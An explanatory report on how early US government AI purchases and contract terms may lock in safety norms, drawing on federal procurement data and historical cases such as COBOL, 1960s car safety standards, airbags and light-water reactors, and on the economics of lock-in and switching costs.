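# How early government AI purchases affect which safety norms become the default

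## How governments buy AI and what lock-in means

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Public bodies get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) this way because few can build their own. Where lawmakers have not yet settled how officials may use these systems, the rules end up in the purchase contract. Some of these rules are safety norms, which are shared expectations about how to build, test or use a system so that it does not cause harm. A norm becomes a default when it applies without anyone making a new decision. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which an earlier choice persists because switching has become expensive or difficult, even though the buyer would now prefer another option.

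US federal spending on AI is growing fast from a small base. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) reports that the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. Potential value, roughly what agencies would pay if they used every option and order in those contracts, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 percent of the potential value. Many civilian agencies also buy AI, but in much smaller amounts. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 28 agencies with AI contracts, up from 17 in 2022, with the Department of Commerce at $197 million and NASA at $45 million.

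The $91.8 billion is the most agencies could spend under contracts they have already signed. They have committed less than 8 percent of it and may never spend most of it. The ceiling still matters for lock-in because placing another order under an existing contract takes far less work than running a new competition. A count of AI contracts also probably misses AI that comes as a feature of ordinary office software. AI is still a small share of federal contracting. Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Government projection that all federal contract spending will pass $1 trillion in fiscal 2026.

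### From stated need to renewal

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets the main rules for civilian AI purchases. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest public account of what happens in practice. It covers 13 AI purchases at four departments and agencies.

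A purchase should begin with a stated need. OMB tells agencies to gather a team with expertise in purchasing, technology, privacy and law, and to judge early whether the system will serve "high-impact" uses, where its output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies do not always start with a need. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not requested. Maven, the Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, started without documented requirements because officials wanted the capability quickly. They later told GAO that without those requirements, they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables.

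Next, the agency publishes its requirements in a solicitation, and suppliers compete. The buyer has the most leverage at this stage. OMB wants agencies to use product demonstrations to look for lock-in before they commit, and to favor offers with portable data and models, clear licenses and transparent prices.

At the award stage, the agency picks a supplier and signs a contract. Terms left out of the contract can be hard to add later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images, but did not obtain certain data rights in the contract. FEMA officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners.

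The system then needs a security authorization, an official decision that it may run on government networks. AI sold through the cloud goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which JD Supra, a legal publisher, describes as an initial condition of entering the market. A supplier that has already passed has a head start on one that has not, regardless of which has the better model.

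The agency is supposed to keep checking a model's performance while using it, because the model can become less reliable as conditions change. GSA does this for USAi, its platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chat models. Staff run successive versions through a set of tests, partly to find out whether a new version justifies a much higher price.

New rules can apply to old contracts when those contracts are renewed. The OMB memorandum covers any option to extend that an agency exercises from about the end of September 2025, even on a contract it signed earlier. Once an agency decides not to extend, it should start working with the vendor to transfer knowledge and data. By August 2026, GSA had agreed to extend some of its OneGov deals, according to Robles (2026) in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*. Suppliers under these government-wide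 agreements include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Much of the money is probably not subject to these checks. The memorandum does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, or common commercial products with embedded AI, and the Pentagon accounts for nearly all the potential contract value.

### Contract vehicles and who can enforce their terms

A contract vehicle is the legal form of a purchase. It determines the standard clauses and how the parties settle disputes, so the same promise can be worth more under one vehicle than another. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), an article by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman, compares the main vehicles.

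**An ordinary federal contract** follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules. When an agency buys AI as a commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy, are the starting point. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor must agree and will often want more money. A fully negotiated contract gives the agency much more room to write its own terms, but it is slow. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award.

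The Contract Disputes Act applies to disputes between the government and a supplier over a contract. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the supplier must usually keep performing while it pursues a claim, and can usually win only money. The government may order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A supplier that objects to a particular use can therefore seek compensation afterwards, but can seldom use the contract to stop it.

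A General Services Administration (GSA) schedule is a catalog of products from approved vendors, with prices and terms that GSA has already negotiated. An agency that orders from it accepts those terms and has little authority to change them. If the master agreement includes the vendor's acceptable-use policy, the agency generally cannot override it. The ordinary disputes process applies because GSA awards schedules under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), but only GSA and the vendor can renegotiate the master terms, and neither will use the system for the agency's work.

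An **other transaction agreement** is not governed by the FAR, and the parties negotiate most of its terms. In July 2025, the Pentagon made such agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements. Each side can enforce only the terms it got into the agreement, and Tillipman points out that these include termination rights and the dispute procedure.

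**A model inside another firm's platform** involves at least two contracts. The agency contracts with the platform supplier, whose software connects staff and data to the model. The model supplier may have only a commercial agreement with the platform supplier. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks this way, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. If the platform supplier agrees to a limit on how the model is used, the government's contract may omit that limit or word it differently. This arrangement may be common, because the vendors that Dawson and colleagues found to lead by contract value, including Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, are known more for integration and consulting than for making models.

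Something similar happens when an agency gets AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as an upgrade to an office-software license. The base agreement governs the new feature, and an agency that wants different AI terms has to renegotiate the whole agreement. Washington Technology expects the commercial defaults to prevail in most such cases.

Tillipman goes further and argues that, in practice, enforcement depends more on the technical controls a supplier keeps after deployment than on contract wording. This argument is strongest for cloud services, where the supplier still runs the model, and weaker where the government or an integrator runs it.

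### What a purchase can fix

First, a purchase can lock in a system's technical architecture, meaning the models, platforms, data formats and interfaces it is built from. GSA designed USAi to offer several companies' models through one platform, so an agency can change models without retraining its staff on a new tool. An agency that buys a chatbot built into its maintenance software can't change models this way. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues similarly that procurement can influence a weapon's design before a legal review assesses whether the military may use it.

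A purchase can also set the evaluation regime, meaning the rules on who tests a system, by what measure, and who sees the results. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster risk. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms it could add. Its officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to run tests after award. The requirement was missing because of the contract FEMA used, not because anyone had decided the tests were unnecessary.

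Usage norms are the rules or expectations about what a system may be used for and who decides. In January 2026, the Pentagon's leadership ordered that contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the supplier. The order led to an open dispute with Anthropic. An acceptable-use policy in a GSA schedule is the opposite kind of norm, because the supplier sets the limits.

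### Tools that reach officials without review

All of this assumes that a government runs a formal purchasing process. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 and found that this often does not happen. The full process had six steps, including a competitive solicitation and a negotiated contract, but city rules let employees use a government purchasing card to buy anything under a set price at their own discretion. The rules use price as a proxy for risk, which works tolerably for office supplies but badly for chatbots, which can pose risks even when they are free.

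Subscriptions costing a few hundred dollars a month and free services such as ChatGPT fell below the threshold, and in these cases the city accepted the vendor's terms unchanged. One technology leader described an employee's use of a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts another well-known case, in which Palantir gave predictive policing software to the New Orleans police. Because the software was a gift, the city's rules did not require a council vote, and key council members did not know about the arrangement. The public learned of it in 2018.

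Cities can close this gap. One of the seven sent every vendor arrangement, including donations, through central review, and three had set up a separate AI review outside the formal purchasing process. The study cannot show how common either practice is, because the researchers found participants through personal contacts and the sample leans toward large cities, which probably have more staff for such work than most.

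Skipping review can weaken or strengthen lock-in. A free tool comes with no multi-year commitment, so a city can drop it at any time. But if the city didn't compare the tool with alternatives at the start, it has no later comparison scheduled, while staff build their routines around the tool.

### A test for lock-in

Establishing lock-in takes more than showing that early decisions influenced later ones. In *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024) argue that large-scale official activity inevitably creates some path dependence, meaning that outcomes depend on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. They add that present US arrangements make the problem worse. If they are right, one can find path dependence almost anywhere. Lock-in, which economists have modeled formally since the 1980s, is a narrower claim,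 and a case should meet three conditions to count as lock-in.

1. **Another choice was open at the start.** The buyer could have taken a different product, insisted on a different term or bought nothing. The Army had such a choice when a vendor proposed AI licenses for a new combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. That would have come to more than $500 million annually, and the Army refused.
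2. **The purchase itself made leaving costlier.** The relevant measure is switching cost, everything a buyer must spend or redo to replace one supplier with another. Converting records, retraining staff and obtaining a new security authorization all count. A general shortage of good rivals does not, because the buyer would have faced it anyway.
3. **The choice persisted after the buyer preferred another.** This is the hardest condition to document. Good evidence would be a replacement that officials ordered and could not complete, or a competition they abandoned because moving was too expensive.

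Few of the purchases described so far meet the conditions for lock-in. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system for detecting signs of suicidal thinking in survey responses, concluded that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost, and retired it in January 2023. FEMA had also retired its damage-assessment system by February 2026, although it had earlier kept the vendor for a further 12 months after its staff saw the model struggle to tell types of dwelling apart. The city interviews come closer to showing lock-in. Three employees regretted contract terms they had negotiated before harms came to light, and Johnson and colleagues note that cities hesitate to break existing contracts. The researchers did not measure what leaving would have cost, though, so it is unclear whether the second condition is met.

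Lock-in is only one reason a product or policy may persist, and other reasons often explain it better. A product may stay because it is still the best available or because the law requires it. Under the rewritten FAR, agencies must use certain government-wide contracts once the procurement policy office designates them as mandatory, unless an exception applies, so an agency's compliance is not evidence about its switching costs. A product or policy may also stay because political leaders want it. AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* summarizes the Biden administration's 2024 purchasing memorandum, which promoted a competitive AI market. The Trump administration rescinded that memorandum in 2025 but kept the aim in its replacement. The two administrations' agreement explains this well enough without switching costs.

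### How one buyer's norm reaches others

Lock-in at one agency and the wider spread of a norm can each happen without the other. A norm can spread from one government buyer to the rest of the market by four main routes.

**Shared product versions.** A supplier that changes its product for a large customer may find it cheaper to sell the changed version to everyone. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) calls the Pentagon the federal government's biggest technology buyer and suggests that its requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. But AI makes up less than one percent of federal contract spending, and agencies often buy commercial products on commercial terms, so the mass market may just as easily influence what the government gets.

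Government buyers often reuse contract text because drafting is slow. Tillipman reports that after the Pentagon's order, GSA proposed a similar "any lawful" requirement for civilian purchases. Cities borrow from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that publishes model contract terms, though most of those in the interview study planned to take only the parts they cared about. States can share whole contracts through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can join without running their own competition. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* reports an analysis of thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. About 77 percent of the provisions were standard boilerplate, 2.4 percent dealt with fairness and accountability, and some contracts ran for a decade or more. Reuse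 therefore spreads mostly ordinary commercial language that lacks AI safety terms.

**Certification.** A supplier that has rebuilt its service to pass FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud services, can offer the same controls to other customers at little extra cost. Other buyers may also accept the certificate in place of their own checks.

A statute or regulation binds everyone in its scope, not only the parties to a contract, and outlasts any one purchase. GSA has taken a step toward regulation with its AI clause, which it issued as a deviation from the existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles 2026) gives the clause's effective date as October 19, 2026, and reports that it includes some of the changes industry groups had requested. Contracts can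 therefore include the clause before the rulemaking is finished, and suppliers will have had months to adapt to it by the time officials write the permanent rule.

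## 1959 to 1985: Federal purchases that set standards for computers, cars and reactors

Federal purchasing terms shaped private markets long before AI. In May 1959, the Pentagon hosted a meeting of computer makers and users who wanted a common programming language for business records. A program for one company's machine usually would not run on another's, so an agency that changed suppliers had to rewrite its software. Committees from industry and government produced COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language. The Pentagon then announced that it would buy or lease only computers with a COBOL compiler, the program that turns COBOL into machine instructions. It exempted a machine if the maker could show that COBOL would not improve the machine's performance. IBM and Honeywell had their own business languages, but both came to supply COBOL as well.

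A maker could call its compiler COBOL and still leave out parts of the language. In the late 1960s, a Navy group under the computer scientist Grace Hopper began writing programs that checked compilers against the published standard. During the 1970s, the government began requiring official testing of COBOL compilers sold to federal agencies. It later tried the same method for computer security.

COBOL meets the first condition for lock-in, because the Pentagon could have chosen a rival language or none. On the second, the purchasing rule made changing computer makers cheaper, as intended, but made changing languages more expensive as agencies accumulated COBOL programs. There is also some evidence for the third condition. The Internal Revenue Service spent more than two decades trying to replace its main file of taxpayer accounts, which runs partly on COBOL. But it would probably have had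 similar trouble leaving any language it had used since the 1960s. The Pentagon's rule helps explain why so much old government software is in COBOL, but it explains less about why agencies find old software hard to replace.

### The 1964 car standards

Congress applied the same method to car safety in August 1964. *Public Law 88-515* (1964) allowed the federal government to buy only cars with the "reasonable passenger safety devices" that GSA required. GSA had a year to publish its standards. The restriction took effect a year and ninety days after publication, which gave manufacturers time to change their designs. The law exempted vehicles for combat and field training.

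GSA issued 17 standards for 1967 models in June 1965, according to GAO's *Effectiveness, Benefits, and Costs of Federal Safety Standards* (1976). The standards were short. *Padded instrument panel and visors for automotive vehicles* (1965) took up one page and *Impact absorbing steering wheel and column displacement for automotive vehicles* (1965) three. GSA's requirements also came to cover door latches, brakes, tires, mirrors, windshield wipers and the order of positions on an automatic gear lever.

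Manufacturers changed their ordinary cars rather than building a special version for the government. In 1966, Time reported that General Motors would make a collapsible steering column and dual brakes standard on all its 1967 models. American Motors planned to buy the columns from General Motors, while Ford and Chrysler would fit their own versions. The magazine mentioned continued government pressure but not GSA's standards. Pressure also came from Congress, which was debating a general safety law that year, and from the states. By GAO's count, about 30 had followed Illinois in requiring front seat belts.

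GSA also had little bargaining power. The federal government bought a tiny fraction of the more than eight million new cars Americans bought each year. When GSA sought 3,177 sedans in early 1968, only American Motors bid, although GSA usually received three or four offers. In a combative trade column, *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, Walberg (1968) blamed the cost of the safety rules. GSA's purchasing commissioner pointed instead to a ten-year-old legal limit of $1,500 per sedan. Manufacturers generally charged dealers more than $1,900 for cars of the size GSA wanted.

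### From purchase standard to national rule

The purchase standards had a larger effect through regulation. In September 1966, Congress passed a law requiring a new safety agency to set standards for all new cars. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* gives the deadline as January 31, 1967, with the rules applying to 1968 models. The agency therefore had less than five months, and GSA's text was already available.

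*An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) lists 22 original national standards for passenger cars and their sources. Sixteen drew on GSA standards. Most of the others came from engineering societies, a Commerce Department rule on seat belts, or what manufacturers already did. The steering-column standard was a rewrite of a GSA document, which Bunch and Kubacki attribute directly to the short deadline. The standard limited the force on a driver's chest to 2,500 pounds when a body struck the steering assembly at 15 miles per hour.

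There is good evidence for the main rival explanation, that both GSA and the new agency set standards that the industry could already meet. Manufacturers had worked on energy-absorbing columns for more than eight years before the national rule, and all General Motors cars and some Chryslers already met it. Door latches, windshield wipers and safety glass were also in production cars before the national standards applied. Bunch and Kubacki found that the industry approved of nearly all the original standards, though it fought one in court and Ford complained about the lack of time. Their ratings of industry opinion rely on a consultant who had monitored safety rules for the manufacturers' association, so they may understate disagreement at the time. The same consultant rated several of the agency's own later standards as questionable or a nuisance.

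The purchase standards still mattered even though these features were already available, because requiring a feature on all cars is different from offering it on some. GSA had already turned engineering practice into rules that an official could enforce.

The standards probably also saved lives. GAO estimated from North Carolina and New York accident records that 1966–68 cars had 15 to 25 percent fewer deaths and serious injuries than older models, and 1969–70 cars had 25 to 30 percent fewer. It found little further improvement in 1971–73 models. The first group includes 1966 cars, which went on sale before GSA's standards applied, so state belt laws and voluntary changes must account for some of the gain.

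None of this amounts to lock-in. The new agency could have written different rules, which satisfies the first condition, but there is little sign that GSA's purchases made later changes expensive. The steering-column standard comes closest to the third condition. The agency proposed tightening it in 1967 and again in 1970, and dropped both proposals after manufacturers objected. But the manufacturers argued that the data did not support a change, and in 1970 the agency itself concluded that its proposal was too severe. The agency did amend the standard in 1975 when a manufacturer wanted a change, exempting cars that met a separate frontal-crash requirement so that General Motors could develop driver airbags.

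GSA seems to have stopped setting standards tougher than the national ones. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970) recommended that GSA "again undertake" advanced standards for federal cars and that regulators learn from the results. The original purchasing duty, which has no end date, was still law in April 2026 (U.S. Code, *Title 40, §17102*), more than sixty years after Congress passed it.

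### The airbag order

In the 1980s, the government tried something closer to the Board's proposal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the national car standards, and GSA ordered 5,000 model-year 1985 Ford Tempos with driver airbags. Ford was the only bidder. The Pentagon bought another 300, and GSA ordered 1,500 more in 1987 for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*. NHTSA also paid to fit airbags to 539 state police cars. When Congress asked about the program, GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) concluded that NHTSA could run it as research and encourage other fleet owners to order such cars.

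The order gave regulators and manufacturers a record of how airbags performed on ordinary roads. By March 1989, the federal Tempos had covered about 250 million miles and the police cars 65 million. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles*, reports 167 crashes in which the airbags inflated, with no known severe or critical injuries. Two airbags inflated without a crash, both in empty parked cars, and the suppliers changed their designs. One driver died when a Tempo hit a heavy truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles per hour and the impact destroyed the electrical system before the airbag could inflate. Roberts worked for NHTSA, and his figures lack a comparison group of similar cars without airbags. They are good evidence that the equipment was reliable but weaker evidence of how many injuries it prevented.

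By 1988, Chrysler had made driver airbags standard on six car lines. The federal order may have encouraged this by showing that airbags worked and giving Ford a head start, but regulation is at least as plausible an explanation. Automotive Fleet (1988), a trade magazine, describes a national rule that NHTSA phased in from the 1987 model year. By the 1990 model year, every new passenger car needed airbags or automatic seat belts, so manufacturers had to install one or the other regardless of what GSA bought. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring airbags themselves.

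The order did little to commit the government to airbags. Of the 5,300 Tempos from 1985, only 1,974 were still in federal service by March 1989. Agencies replaced cars every few years and could have gone back to cars without airbags each time. A software platform that holds an agency's records does not wear out every few years.

### The Navy's reactor and civilian power

Reactors are a better example of lock-in. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers in the 1950s had other options, including heavy water, gas with graphite, and liquid sodium. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor program, wanted a compact power source for submarines. He chose pressurized light water for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled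 reactor in another submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after trouble with the steam equipment.

The move to civilian power was quick. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, put Rickover's group in charge of the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Westinghouse, which had built the reactor for the *Nautilus*, supplied a pressurized-water design, and the plant began producing electricity in December 1957. In the 1960s, Westinghouse and General Electric sold light-water plants to utilities at fixed prices, taking on much of the risk of cost overruns. Those orders gave both companies more experience with light water while other designs remained at the prototype stage.

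The economist Robin Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water reactors became locked in through increasing returns, the tendency of a technology to become more attractive as more people adopt it. Navy development gave light water a lead before a civilian market existed. Utilities then chose it because it was the best-understood design, and their orders extended the lead. By the time the alternatives were ready, they were too far behind to catch up. Cowan adds that light water was probably the inferior technology.

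That last step is the weakest, because light water may have won on merit. Light-water reactors are compact, water is cheap and familiar to engineers, and the Navy dropped sodium only after trying it at sea. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled commercial plant in Colorado, was out of service for much of its short life before its owner closed it in 1989. France had built several plants with its own gas-cooled design but gave it up for light water in 1969. A defender of Cowan's argument could answer that early plants of any type perform badly and that France was buying American experience as much as an American design. Both readings fit the evidence, because nobody gave the rival designs as much money and practice and then compared the results. Canada developed and kept a heavy-water design, which suggests that a government willing to support an alternative could avoid light water.

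The Navy's purchase was only one part of a much larger federal effort. According to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the AEC accounted for about 20 percent of all federal research and development spending in the early postwar years and about 10 percent by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 percent of the AEC's share. Federal protection against liability for accidents was a further subsidy. The study estimates that this protection was worth at least as much through 2005 as all the AEC's spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the estimate highly uncertain. These programs help explain why civilian nuclear power grew, but they explain the choice of light water only to the extent that the money favored it.

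The first condition for lock-in clearly holds, since the Navy had other designs to choose from. The second holds in part. Switching from light water meant giving up trained staff, experienced suppliers and operating records that military spending had helped create, but utilities faced most of that loss, and the Navy, as the original buyer, never wanted to switch. Evidence for the third condition is weak in the reactor market itself but stronger in the licensing rules.

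### Licensing rules for one kind of reactor

Regulators wrote detailed safety rules as applications arrived, and nearly all the applications were for light-water plants. The AEC's general design criteria of 1971 set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already approved. Its 1974 rule on emergency cooling was narrower, covering light-water reactors with uranium oxide pellets in zirconium-alloy tubes. These rules made sense for the plants utilities were building, but a company with a gas-cooled or molten-salt reactor had to work out which requirements applied, ask for exemptions from others and propose substitutes.

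The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing from the AEC in 1975 and kept this approach. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the two existing routes, the two-step Part 50 and the one-step Part 52, as largely tailored to large light-water reactors. The rules did not prohibit other designs, and in December 2023 the NRC used Part 50 to approve construction of Hermes, a salt-cooled test reactor from Kairos Power. But the rules made applications for other designs more work and gave light water an advantage unrelated to how well those designs might perform.

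The Navy's reactor purchases are the closest precedent for a government purchase shaping safety rules around one technology, though their influence was indirect. The Navy bought reactors, its suppliers sold similar ones to utilities, and regulators wrote rules for what the utilities proposed to build. No one ever had to decide that every future reactor should use light water. Car regulators, by contrast, took text directly from a purchasing standard, but that text described features that several manufacturers could supply.

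In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write a "technology-inclusive" framework, meaning one that would work for different reactor designs, by the end of 2027. The NRC approved that framework, Part 53, on March 25, 2026, more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rule, the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on April 29. In it, the NRC acknowledges that it developed its earlier requirements mainly for light-water reactors. Part 53 relies more on risk analysis and the safety results a plant must achieve, and less on prescribed equipment.

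The seven years between the instruction and the new rule are the best evidence in this history for the third condition, because the older rules remained the only routes to a license even after lawmakers had stated a preference for something else. But the delay mainly shows that a regulator needs a long time to replace detailed technical requirements, and the Navy's original purchase is only a distant cause of it.

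Part 53 also adds to the older rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Parts 50 and 52 remain available and that developers of existing reactor types can use Part 53 too. The older parts may also change. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the NRC issued Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations under a presidential order.

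## 1985 to 2014: The theory of lock-in and its tests on government purchases

Cowan based his account of light-water reactors on the theory of increasing returns, which the economist W. Brian Arthur developed in the 1980s. The best-known version of the theory is his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

### How a small lead becomes permanent

Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Before anyone has bought either, half the buyers value A at 10 and B at 6, and the other half do the reverse. Each purchase adds 1 to that technology's value for later buyers, perhaps because more people know how to use it or more software works with it. Buyers choose whichever technology is worth more to them at the time.

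| Earlier adopters | Buyer who prefers A | Buyer who prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 10, B 6: buys A | A 6, B 10: buys B |
| 4 of A, none of B | A 14, B 6: buys A | A 10, B 10: a tie |
| 5 of A, none of B | A 15, B 6: buys A | A 11, B 10: buys A |
| 12 of A, 7 of B | A 22, B 13: buys A | A 18, B 17: buys A |

Once A leads by more than four adopters, both types choose it, because its lead outweighs the four-point preference that half of them have for B. Every further sale widens the lead. B wins the same way if it gets more than four ahead.

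The order in which buyers arrive decides which technology wins. Suppose five of ten buyers prefer technology A and five prefer B. If the five who prefer A come first, all ten buy A, and likewise for B. If the two types alternate, each technology gets five buyers and either could still win. When both types are equally common and arrive at random, it takes 25 purchases on average for one technology to get five ahead.

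Reversing the outcome gets more expensive with each sale. When A is five ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to get a buyer who prefers B to choose it. When A is 20 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 16. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily undo lock-in, and that buyers who try to guess what others will choose can make it worse.

In this model, a government can have a large effect by buying early, even if it buys little. If an agency orders five copies of A before anyone else arrives, the market will settle on A. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2006), a survey of this literature, uses the term "excess early power" to mean that early adopters' preferences count for more than those of later adopters.

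Arthur's model also assumes that a technology improves only by gaining adopters, which is a poor description of AI models. Suppose A is five ahead and the maker of B releases a version worth 6 more to everyone. Buyers who prefer B now value A at 11 and B at 16, so they go back to B and the contest reopens. AI suppliers release new models every few months, and a lead in model quality can disappear that quickly. Data formats, staff routines and testing procedures change more slowly, so Arthur's model fits them better.

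Lock-in is not necessarily a mistake, either. In the ten-buyer example, the combined value to buyers is 125 if they all end up with A or all end up with B, and 120 if they split evenly.

### The keyboard dispute

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the typewriter market had locked in the wrong keyboard because of timing. Competition, he wrote, "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak's rival layout of the 1930s could not break in, even though, according to a claim David repeated, retraining typists on it would pay for itself in about ten days.

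The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in 1990. They pointed to a 1956 test for GSA in which Earle Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's layout. The typists needed more than 25 days of four-hour sessions just to regain their old speed. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) adds that QWERTY solved a serious but temporary problem about as well as its designers could have managed in 1873. That is compatible with lock-in, since a layout can outlast the problem it solved, but it doesn't show that any other layout is worth switching to.

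Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for the same effect in laboratory markets in 2009. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. This is useful evidence against the idea that buyers easily become locked in, but it applies less to an agency with years of records in one supplier's format, because a laboratory game is much easier to leave.

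The more lasting part of the reply is the distinction Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) draw in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* between three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice persists but is no worse than the alternatives, as in the ten-buyer example. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people did not get a feasible alternative even though they knew, or could have found out, that it was better.

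Only third-degree path dependence implies an avoidable error. A buyer who chose well on the information available made no mistake that a better process would have caught, and keeping the product isn't a mistake if switching would cost more than it gained. An agency can therefore meet all three conditions for lock-in set out earlier, including preferring another product, without anyone having made an avoidable error.

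The distinction affects what a government should do. The city employees who regretted their contract terms had a second-degree problem. They had negotiated the terms before harms came to light, so careful drafting might not have helped them. They needed a way to reopen the terms once they learned more. FEMA's missing data rights look closer to a third-degree problem, because the agency could have asked for those rights at the start.

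Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that third-degree cases should be rare, because whoever owns the better technology can pay early adopters to choose it. They rework an example of Arthur's in which A is worth 10 to the first buyer and B only 4, but B gains value faster. If the owners expect 100 buyers, B's owner can outbid A's, because B's owner can profitably spend up to 2,090 to attract them and A's owner only 1,450.

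Their main real-world example is home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA introduced the rival VHS format there in the summer of 1977. Buyers clearly preferred VHS because its tapes recorded for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months despite Betamax's head start.

Technology companies have taken the theory seriously. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that Sun launched the Java programming language based on Arthur's ideas. Suppliers may have offered agencies one-dollar AI subscriptions in 2025 for similar reasons. The ownership argument applies much less well to safety norms. The owner of a better model can subsidize early customers and recover the money from later profits, but nobody owns a better testing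 clause in the same way, so nobody has a comparable reason to subsidize it.

### What a locked-in buyer pays

Arthur's model requires a market of buyers who affect one another. Switching costs can also lock in a single agency. Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical suppliers, one buyer and two periods.

Suppose the service costs either supplier 100 a period to provide, switching costs the buyer 60, and nobody discounts the future. The buyer needs the service enough to pay more than 160 for it. It is easiest to start with the second period:

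1. In period two, the rival offers its cost, 100. Moving would cost the buyer another 60, so the incumbent can charge just under 160 and keep the customer. It makes a profit of 60.
2. In period one, both suppliers know that the winner will make that 60 later. Each is willing to lose up to 60 now to win the contract, so competition pushes the first price down to 40.

The buyer pays 40 and then 160, for a total of 200. Without a switching cost, it would have paid 100 twice, the same total. In general, if the costs are *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the switching cost is *s*, the prices are *c*₁ − *s* and *c*₂ + *s*, so *s* cancels out in the total. A very low first price followed by a steep increase therefore does not prove that the buyer got a bad deal.

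This result depends on assumptions that may not hold. If switching cost 150 instead of 60, the first price would have to be −50, meaning the supplier would pay the agency to take its product. A supplier that stopped at zero would still charge 250 in the second period, so the buyer would pay 50 more overall. Suppliers may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. In government, the office that benefits from the introductory price may not be the one that pays for the renewal.

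After reviewing more realistic models, Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs usually raise prices overall. They also find that the incumbent's advantage is limited, because a supplier with many captive customers often keeps its prices high and leaves new customers to smaller rivals. Agencies that have not yet bought AI could therefore still have a good choice of suppliers while those that have are locked in.

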